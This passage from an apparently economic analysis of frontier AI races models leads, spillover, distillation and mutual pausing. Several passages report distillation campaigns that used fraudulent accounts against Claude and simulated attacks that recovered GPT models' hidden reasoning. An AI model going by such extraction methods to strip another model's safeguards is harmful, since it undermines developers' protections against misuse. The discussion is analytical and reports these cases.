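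|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.01 | 100% |

The compounding lead makes the outcome more dangerous if the race ends within about 20 months and safer if it ends later. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern is fairly general. In this version of the model, enmity cannot rise above 1, but the gap has no upper limit. Once the gap reaches 1, even a follower that takes no precautions cannot overtake a leader that takes all of them. The view that a lead allows more safety is therefore most convincing late in a long race, provided that nobody has built a dangerous system before then.

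The table goes beyond Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends. Each row is therefore a separate race with a different gap. This limitation matters for both the leader and the follower. In a single race, the leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, so it uses all of its spare gap for safety. If the race continues and the lead compounds, any gap the leader doesn't use will grow, so it might keep some. Δ/e then shows how much safety the leader's gap allows, which may be more than the leader chooses.

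### Whether a leader wants to keep running

Economists have asked whether a company that dominates a market tries harder or less hard than a newcomer to invent the next product. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason for it to try less hard. Suppose the leader's current model earns 60 and a better one would earn 100. The leader gains only 40 from the better model because it gives up the income from the old one, while a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain 100. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it suggests that a leader has less reason to hurry.

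Arrow's leader faces no threat of entry. Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, considered a leader who will lose the invention to a newcomer if it doesn't get it first. Suppose that a single firm would earn 100, but that if the newcomer got the invention, the two would share the market, with the newcomer earning 50 and the leader 30. Their combined 80 is less than 100 because competition lowers prices. Getting the invention first is therefore worth 70 to the leader (100 instead of 30) and 50 to the newcomer, so the leader would outbid the newcomer in an auction for it.

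Unlike an auction, research has no certain winner. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1983) modelled a race in which nobody knows when either firm will succeed. If the new product takes over the whole market, both firms are competing for the same 100, but the leader also earns money from its current product until somebody succeeds. Investing more would bring the end of that income closer, so the leader invests less than the newcomer, which has no such income to lose. Reinganum showed that this also holds if the invention takes over nearly the whole market.

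Each of these results describes part of what an AI leader does. Gilbert and Newbery's auction resembles the purchase of scarce chips, data centre sites and senior researchers, where the highest bidder can be fairly sure of getting what it pays for. A leader with close rivals has good reason to outbid them, particularly if a rival that caught up would also cut off the revenue that funds the leader's next round of research. Reinganum's race is closer to the search for a breakthrough that would make existing models obsolete, in which a leader with a profitable product may be more patient than its rivals.

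The replacement effect is probably weak for an AI leader with close rivals. If competitors are about to release something better, the leader will soon lose the income from its current model anyway, so it loses little by replacing the model itself. Rapid growth weakens the effect further, because if the next model would earn ten times as much as the present one, the leader gives up only a tenth of the new income. Arrow's argument is stronger for a secure leader, one that no rival can catch, in a market that has stopped growing so fast. Even then, it predicts only slower research, not more spending on safety, since the leader could pay the money it saves to its shareholders.

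### What a leader has to lose

Research on banks offers a more direct reason for a profitable company to be careful. When a bank's deposits are insured, its owners have a reason to gamble, because they keep the winnings while the insurer bears most of the losses. Franchise value, the future profit the owners lose if the bank fails, restrains them. Suppose a gamble raises this year's expected profit by 5 but adds a 10% chance of failure. If the bank's future profits are worth 100, the added risk costs it 10 on average, so it declines the gamble. If they are worth 40, the risk costs it only 4, so it accepts.

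Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found evidence that large American banks with higher expected profits took less risk. He compared each bank's market value with its book value, reasoning that investors pay more for a bank they expect to be highly profitable. Banks with a higher market value relative to book value held more capital as a buffer against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, suggesting that depositors thought them less likely to fail. Keeley concluded that growing competition had reduced the value of banks' expected profits and led them to take more risk. The correlation alone cannot prove this, since good management could make a bank both valuable and cautious.

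Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) explained the mechanism in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Banks that compete for deposits have to offer higher interest, which reduces their future profits until gambling becomes worthwhile. Regulators can make banks hold more capital, so that owners lose more of their own money if the bank fails. But capital is expensive, so this rule also reduces future profits, which weakens the motive for caution. The three economists therefore proposed adding a ceiling on deposit interest. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) objected in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that banks with little competition charge borrowers more, which leads the borrowers to take bigger risks. The relationship between competition and safety is therefore unsettled even in banking.

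A compounding lead in AI should raise the leader's franchise value for the same reason that it raises the prize. The leader may therefore become more cautious, while the follower, who has less to protect and more to win, may become more reckless.

Banks and AI developers differ in who bears the harm, which weakens the analogy. The losses from a bank's failure fall mainly on its owners, creditors and insurer, although a crisis can spread. An AI disaster could also kill people outside the company or destroy their property. A developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its franchise value gives it no reason to avoid harm beyond that amount.

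The other difference is that a rival can destroy the leader's franchise, whereas a careful bank can usually expect to survive a reckless competitor's failure. Suppose the leader's future profits are worth 100, but there is a 60% chance that a rival will cause a disaster whatever the leader does. Those profits are then worth only 40 to the leader, so it accepts the same gamble as the bank with 40 to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which a catastrophe strikes every competitor alike, so its size does not affect the decision to race.

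Franchise value also gives the leader a reason to hurry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that such an industry should regulate itself. Future profits on that scale would give a company's owners a strong reason to avoid a disaster, but also to keep rivals from overtaking them.

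A valuable lead makes a developer careful only if the developer can pause without much risk of losing it. Let V be the leader's franchise value, p the chance of disaster that it adds by skipping safety work, and k the chance of losing its lead that it adds by doing the work. Rushing has an expected cost of pV. Waiting has an expected cost of kV plus the earnings from an earlier release. If V is large, those earnings hardly matter, and the leader waits only if p is greater than k. Doubling V doubles both pV and kV, so it doesn't change which is larger. Suppose that V is 1,000, skipping the work adds a 10% chance of disaster, and an early release earns 5. Rushing then costs 100. If waiting adds a 3% chance of losing the lead, it costs 35, so the leader waits. If waiting adds a 15% chance, it costs 155, so the leader rushes.

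### Knowing the size of a lead

A developer can therefore safely give up part of its lead only if it knows roughly how long the lead is and expects to keep enough of it. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it could use up the entire lead of today's American models, which Anthropic estimates at several months, though it calls such estimates uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long, and how an advantage in one model would translate into military dominance. A developer may be months ahead at writing software but only level with its rivals in a capability that matters more.

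*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps explain why uncertainty discourages a pause. It represents the leader's chance of winning as an S-shaped (logistic) function of its advantage, and the curve flattens as the technology becomes less predictable. Under the standard form of this function, a pause that halved the leader's advantage from 1 to 0.5 would leave its chance of winning above 99% if uncertainty were 0.1, but would cut it from 88% to 73% if uncertainty were 0.5. The loss shrinks again when uncertainty is so high that the outcome is close to a coin toss. At an uncertainty of 5, the chance would fall only from 55% to 52%, but a leader with those odds is hardly secure.

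Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster can become more likely when developers know more about one another. In the case of two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. If each knows only its own, the average chance of disaster is 33%, and if both know everything, it is 42%. When capabilities are public, a team that is far ahead can be careful, but two closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

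Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about pacing, which means developing more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. According to Gan's summary, they find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose once and cannot react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete over a long period. A firm is unlikely to hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. AI developers release systems and change their plans repeatedly, so the later model seems the better guide here. Racing may make the problem worse because it encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

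A pause can also fail if the leader completes its safety work but loses the lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, gives this as a reason not to promise to pause alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the company's earlier promise gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher level of capability, because reaching that level could trigger costly precautions or even a pause.

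However, slowing down may shrink a lead by less than these calculations assume. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American development would slow Chinese companies too, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have less advanced technology to steal. If a six-month pause by the leader also slowed the follower by a third, the lead would shrink by four months. Some precautions barely slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers proposed laws that would require the largest developers to publish, among other things, the rules they set for their models. It puts the cost at 1–2%, which is small compared with America's roughly tenfold advantage in compute. A country with that advantage could adopt such laws with little risk to its lead, even if it didn't know the lead's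 exact size, but the laws would not provide the months of extra testing that Amodei has in mind.

Rivals may also react to how a leader stays ahead. Bauschard asks how China would respond if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chip restrictions that widened the gap by half would leave the leader's safety unchanged if they also raised the follower's enmity by half.

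Finally, a government may think its lead is too valuable to use up on safety work. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump said the United States was ahead of China but opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". A leader that believes this itself has high enmity. It would accept a pause only if it were almost certain to keep its lead, and it would have to judge this before knowing how long the safety work would take.

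## The case that rivals catch up before a lead compounds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the usual assumption behind a leader's refusal to slow down for safety, that staying ahead will be worth a great deal. They regard AI as a "normal technology", more like electricity or the internet than like nuclear weapons, and expect the knowledge of how to build it to spread quickly. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that nobody can keep secrets in a field where hundreds of thousands of people work, mostly in private companies. In it, they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones and expected no lasting American advantage.

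Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a few months' lead in models matters little. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their spread through society. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, partly because firms had to retrain workers and reorganise. A country that uses AI well could therefore gain more than the country that builds the best model first. If so, the gain from being first is modest. The steady lead in the earlier example is worth 100 if it lasts for ever, but only about 5 if it ends after six months.

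Economists partly support this view. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect intense competition among models behind the frontier but expect a few companies to dominate the frontier itself, because large developers can spread their costs over more customers and uses. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, see strong competition but think a handful of companies could still end up dominating the market.

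A developer could also build a compounding lead despite slow adoption, because it can use a model in its own research long before most firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI already automates a significant part of AI research, and that shortages of compute and real-world data still limit progress. They concede they could be wrong about this.

### How a lead leaks

Spillover occurs when a leader's knowledge or capability passes to its rivals, most openly through publication. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and other companies built on it. Some developers also publish a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. A leader that keeps its own weights secret cannot stop rivals from publishing theirs. Followers can therefore reach the level of the best open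 model, though that may still be some way behind the frontier.

Staff who change employers take with them knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites an estimate by Tambe and Hitt that, in information technology (IT) in general, firms that hired experienced workers from other IT-intensive firms gained the equivalent of 20–30% of those firms' returns on their own IT investment. Frontier AI may differ, since a researcher who joins a company with few chips cannot repeat the most expensive experiments.

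A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it. Chip suppliers also narrow the gap by selling to the leader's rivals, since a better chip helps every developer that can buy it. That does little for a poorer rival during a shortage, or for one barred by export restrictions. Customers can also limit a lead by using several providers. If they send only their hardest tasks to the best model, the leader earns extra only on those tasks and sees only part of their usage.

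American developers worry most about rivals catching up through distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had extensively distilled Chinese models. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, so their claims are weak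 evidence of how much distillation helps rivals catch up.

There are technical reasons to expect an imperfect copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that frontier models now learn largely by trial and error, and that imitating the resulting behaviour works badly on long tasks. One small mistake can put the imitator in a situation that its examples never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Developers also hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

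That test covers only hidden reasoning, and a rival can still learn from the answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. So a company that sells answers to the public has little control over where they end up.

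### Why copying can cap a lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and stay ahead. The two differ if the follower would move at a different speed once the leader stopped.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader advances one unit a month. The follower advances half a unit on its own and also copies a fixed share of the gap each month. The gap grows until copying adds another half unit a month, and then both advance at the same speed.

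| Share of the gap copied per month | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader halts | Longest possible lag at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |

The last column is the most favourable to the catch-up view. If the follower copies 10% of the gap each month, it is never more than ten months behind, even if the leader keeps accelerating. The capability gap may grow enormously, but a wider gap also gives the follower more to copy each month.

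This cap disappears if copying becomes harder as the leader advances. The follower may lack the compute to use what it has learned, or the leader may stop releasing its best models.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

A leader that sells its best model earns revenue but gives rivals outputs to learn from. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) study an incumbent whose rival buys its outputs, trains a cheaper model on them and competes for the same customers.

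Suppose customers value the incumbent's model at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of 50, half of them buy it. The rival then builds a copy that is worth half as much to each customer. The rival earns the most revenue by charging 12.50, which attracts everyone who values the original at between 25 and 75. The incumbent keeps only those above 75, so its sales to customers fall by half. The share of customers with a model rises from a half to three-quarters. The example holds the incumbent's price fixed, as Sen and colleagues do. A price cut would win back some customers but earn less from each.

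Sen and colleagues find that when copying is detectable, a large enough penalty can stop it completely, though the incumbent may then charge monopoly prices. Otherwise, the incumbent can undercut the copy with its own cheap version, but this is profitable only if it can produce that version cheaply enough. A penalty that stops copying would also make the lead more valuable, giving developers more reason to race for it.

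In this model, a copy can approach the original but never match it. Real followers, however, can combine copying with their own research. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese developers now mix distillation with other training methods. If the copied AI model is good at AI research, the follower can also use it to build the next one without having paid for the earlier generations.

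The leader could avoid much of this by keeping its best model for internal use, which would protect its research advantage and make it harder for rivals to learn from the model. But it would then give up usage data and revenue, leaving less money for the compute that research needs. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that a new capability earns nothing until the firm deploys it. This tradeoff makes it difficult for the leader to benefit fully from all the feedback loops behind a compounding lead at once. A leader with patient investors can withhold its model for longer. It can also compromise by selling a weaker version or admitting only trusted customers.

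### When customer data protects the leader

Rivals can copy a model's answers more easily than the records of how customers use it. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) examines when such records protect an incumbent. In its model, two firms compete for the same customers in every period. A product's value is its basic quality plus the improvement from what the firm has learned through past sales. Firms may sell at a loss to gain data because they expect to profit from a better product later.

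Let f(N) be the value of what a firm has learned after N periods of sales, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that firms put on the next period relative to the present one. If a firm serves the market from now on, the average value of its learning is

A = (1 − δ)·[f(N) + δ·f(N + 1) + δ²·f(N + 2) + …]

The entrant wins if its basic product is better than the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's A minus the entrant's A. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm can still learn as well as what it already knows. In the table, δ is 0.9, the incumbent has five periods of data and the entrant has none.

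| Value gained from each period of data | Incumbent's data advantage today | How much better the entrant's basic product must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both firms, up to a total of 10 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 7, then 2, then 1, then nothing, for both firms | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 for the incumbent, up to 10; 1.6 for the entrant, up to 16 | 5 | −0.7 |

When the first data are the most useful, the incumbent has a larger advantage today but less protection against an entrant, which can learn nearly everything in three periods. An entrant that learns more from the same data can win even if its basic product is slightly worse. In both cases, the entrant has to sell at a loss at first. The model leaves out fixed costs, but a new frontier developer also has to pay for data centres before it has many customers.

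In Hagiu and Wright's model, whichever firm wins the first period keeps winning and its advantage grows, so followers do not routinely catch up. To catch up, an entrant needs a better product or a better way of learning before the incumbent gets too far ahead.

A firm's protection also depends on who benefits from its data. Hagiu and Wright call it across-user learning when a developer uses one customer's corrections to improve its model for everyone. Within-user learning, in which an assistant learns one person's habits, discourages that person from switching but doesn't attract new customers. An entrant wins under the same condition in both cases, but the winner earns less from within-user learning, because customers who know they will become attached to a product demand a lower price at the start. A firm is best protected when it has both kinds. Customers then want the product they expect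 others to choose, since they will benefit from everyone else's data and find it hard to leave.

Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give further reasons why a data advantage may not last: data can go out of date, and rivals can find substitutes or copy visible improvements without seeing the data behind them. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, challenge the claim that large data holdings keep newcomers out of generative AI. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, objects that market power increasingly comes from controlling the flow of future data, and uses Google's search monopoly as a case study.

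How quickly the returns to data diminish for AI developers probably varies with the task. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations. Public text is a poor substitute for that experience. Where a rare failure does serious harm, the last improvements in reliability may also be worth more than the early ones, so returns to data need not diminish as they would for an assistant that drafts emails. Narayanan's point is about slow adoption, but it could also mean that the developer whose models organisations adopt first gains an advantage.

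### What short leads mean for safety

If rivals soon catch up, developers have less to gain from cutting tests to be first. The follower may also slow down if it expects to copy the leader. Similarly, Hagiu and Wright find that when an incumbent may have to share its data, an entrant that expects to receive it may compete less aggressively beforehand.

But imitation also lowers prices. A company that can barely recover the cost of training a model has little money left for safety work that customers don't notice, and it has less future profit to protect. When many rivals are close together, each may feel pressure to hurry, which is consistent with the result on divided industries that Gan cites. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

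Short leads can make the race safer or more dangerous under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader's safety equals its gap divided by the follower's enmity. They shrink the gap, but they also lower enmity, because a loser that expects to catch up minds losing less. Suppose enmity starts at 0.8 and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Safety starts at 25% and stays there if enmity falls to 0.4. It rises to 50% if enmity falls to 0.2, and drops to about 17% if enmity falls only to 0.6.

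The cost of testing a model before release depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a new model earns extra income for six months before rivals match it. If they match it through their own research, a two-month test uses up a third of that time. If they can catch up only by distilling the model, they cannot start until its release, so the test delays the six months of extra income but does not shorten them. At an annual discount rate of 10%, that delay reduces the income's present value by less than 2%. Developers should therefore face less pressure to cut testing when rivals catch up through distillation than when they do so through their own research.

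Distillation creates a different danger, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that such copies could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A leader could make its own model safe and still contribute to a disaster by selling access that others use to copy it.

Copying can also bring a follower to dangerous capabilities before it knows how to handle them. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Suppose both start level, and a dangerous capability is 24 units away. A follower that copies 10% of the gap each month gets there after about 29 months, with as much safety knowledge as the leader had after 14 months. Without copying, it would take 48 months and arrive with as much as the leader had after 24 months. The danger would be smaller if the follower adopted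 the leader's safety research too, but it can profit from the capabilities without doing so.

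## The case that a shared risk of disaster restrains the race

A disaster caused by any one competitor could ruin them all, so each may have a selfish reason to slow down, whoever is ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. Without enforcement, firms can slow down together only if each finds it profitable to hold back while its rivals do.

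### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh worked out when this would be profitable. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so a follower adds no danger by catching up.

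Until a disaster happens, each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances alone by 0.1 units raises its profit by 22%. If its rival takes the same step, the gain falls to about 11%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

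Two firms that are level at the threshold can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing at speed g, which is free of risk. The danger from racing may grow as they move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. At a rate of 0.9, a disaster would strike after 1.1 periods on average, where a period is the time a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed.

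When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, compared with g(α − β) when both pace at speed g. They prefer to pace together if the effective hazard is higher than the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival always races, a leader that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress, while the rival advances as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard than pacing together.

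These two cutoffs determine which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose they discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.345. Both would rather pace, but each will race if it is sure the other will. These numbers are illustrative and do not correspond to years or dollars.

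Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose. Below the lower cutoff, racing can be best for both firms yet far too dangerous for the public, because neither firm counts the hazard externality, the part of the risk that falls on others.

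### When a leader waits for its rival

One firm may start ahead of the other. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the threshold slows down or stops while the follower races. Once the follower catches up, both pace. The leader gives up a profitable lead because it expects both firms to grow safely afterwards.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 units. If it advances at half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 periods. The table shows each plan's value to the leader per unit of its current profit. The value 0.3699 follows from the model's formulas, and Fudenberg and Koh report the other two.

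| Leader's plan | Follower will pace once level | Follower will always race |
|---|---|---|
| Let the follower catch up | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Race immediately | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

The leader waits only if the follower will stop racing once they are level. If the follower would keep racing, the leader would give up its lead for a short period of safety, and the dangerous race would then resume with a stronger rival.

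A larger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the follower takes longer to catch up and the leader gives up more. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the formulas imply that the leader will not wait once its lead exceeds about 0.29 units, the point at which it earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. A larger lead has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, mainly because winning by a wider margin brings no extra benefit there. Here, every extra unit of capability raises profit. Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down however large its lead is.

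Firms also have to stop early, because a model already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause, and they bear that risk without any growth until safety catches up. With the same constant hazard, two firms that are level with each other would rather keep racing than pause once they are more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. They could get that far in an eighth of a period at full speed.

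### How secrecy undermines restraint

In the model so far, each firm can see its rival's progress, but real developers use AI systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new capability becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed delay.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and each will race forever if it sees the other break the agreement. A firm that secretly speeds up is safe from retaliation until its new models appear. If that takes L periods, the firm can gain (1 − g)L units on its rival, and it keeps this lead once both race. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore survive only if the delay is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 0.61 periods, during which a firm can build a lead of 0.30 units. Above the upper cutoff,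 the delay does not matter because the danger deters a firm from racing even when its rival cannot see it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their model may understate the problem of hidden progress because it assumes that a hidden system has no effect until its release, while a real developer can use one to speed up its own research.

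States would also find such monitoring difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

However, faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only permanently. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race forever. If they learn sooner, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When firms only partly trust each other, better monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast.

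### What a compounding lead would change

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, so the effects of a compounding lead are inferred from the model's formulas and are not a result that Fudenberg and Koh claim.

One effect would be to make a rival's progress more harmful, which a higher β can represent. The table keeps the threshold's speed at 0.5, the discount rate at 3 and the hazard at a constant 0.9.

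| α | β | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Largest lead at which the leader waits | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Raising β alone from 1 to 1.5 favours restraint. Firms that race together cancel out more of each other's gains, so they are willing to pace at a lower level of danger. The upper cutoff does not change, so racing remains an equilibrium wherever it was one before.

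When a lead does more damage to the rival (a higher β), pacing can survive a slightly longer delay in detection. A cheating firm's gain before detection comes from its own progress, which β does not affect, but the rival's retaliation then hurts the cheating firm more.

However, a compounding lead should also make a firm's own progress more valuable, because capability gained now helps it gain more later. The last row therefore raises α and β by one unit each. Racing together brings the same growth as in the first row, so the lower cutoff does not move, but the upper cutoff rises to 1.5. The leader now refuses to give up a lead of more than 0.09 units, and pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than 0.19 periods. If a compounding lead works this way, cooperation would still be possible but much more fragile, especially when developers keep their best models secret.

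The contest in *Racing to Ruin* supports the same conclusion. Two firms divide a growing market according to their capabilities, and the hazard rises as they advance. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.8. If market shares respond one and a half times as strongly to a gap in capability, the formula raises that limit to 1.05, so the firms can develop more dangerous technology before they stop.

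Changing α and β still leaves both firms equally fast. Suppose instead that the leader is so far ahead in compute and research that the follower's top speed is no higher than the speed of the safety threshold. The follower could then never catch a leader that paces itself, so the two would never reach the point where they pace together. With a constant hazard, the leader would slow down only above the upper cutoff, which is 1 in the original example, so it would race at 0.9. Between the cutoffs, a leader that no rival can catch would therefore show less restraint than one with a rival close behind.

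Compounding could also increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly produces a better one, could create a large gap between competitors but would also make it easier to lose control. It therefore lowers its estimate of what a country gains by racing, even against rivals that do not race. In the last row of the table, racing would stop being an equilibrium if the hazard rose from 0.9 to more than 1.5. The effect of a compounding lead depends on whether it raises the danger more than the rewards of getting ahead.

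### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks whether two states would choose a moratorium, or complete halt, on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state either pauses or races. If the winner has raced, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on four variables:

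- the gap in capability between the states
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1
- the cost C of losing control of the AI, where a safe victory is worth 1
- uncertainty about the technology

A state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win but risks a disaster. It prefers to join its rival's pause if

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1

where L is its chance of losing if both pause and σ is the uncertainty. Because W multiplies the first term, a larger prize for winning requires a proportionately larger fear of disaster to offset it, apart from the constant.

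The next table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1. In the unequal case, the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

| State | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | Any | 1.4 |
| Follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

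If two equal states each put the harm from a disaster at 2, they can sustain a mutual pause, because neither gains by breaking it. They can also keep racing if each expects the other to race. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the level of harm at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 has a similar effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

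A compounding lead would probably increase both W and the gap. A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. At a cost of 2, the leader in the table pauses and the follower races, because racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The follower would join the pause only if W fell below about 0.66. The model therefore supports the view that a secure leader can act cautiously, but the follower may take advantage of that caution by racing.

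*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the state fears a disaster enough. The paper cites open letters, international summits and polls as signs that this fear is growing, but accepts that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Polls and letters are indirect evidence of how governments weigh the risk. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model covers a single decision, so it cannot show whether a state would keep pausing as its lead shrank.

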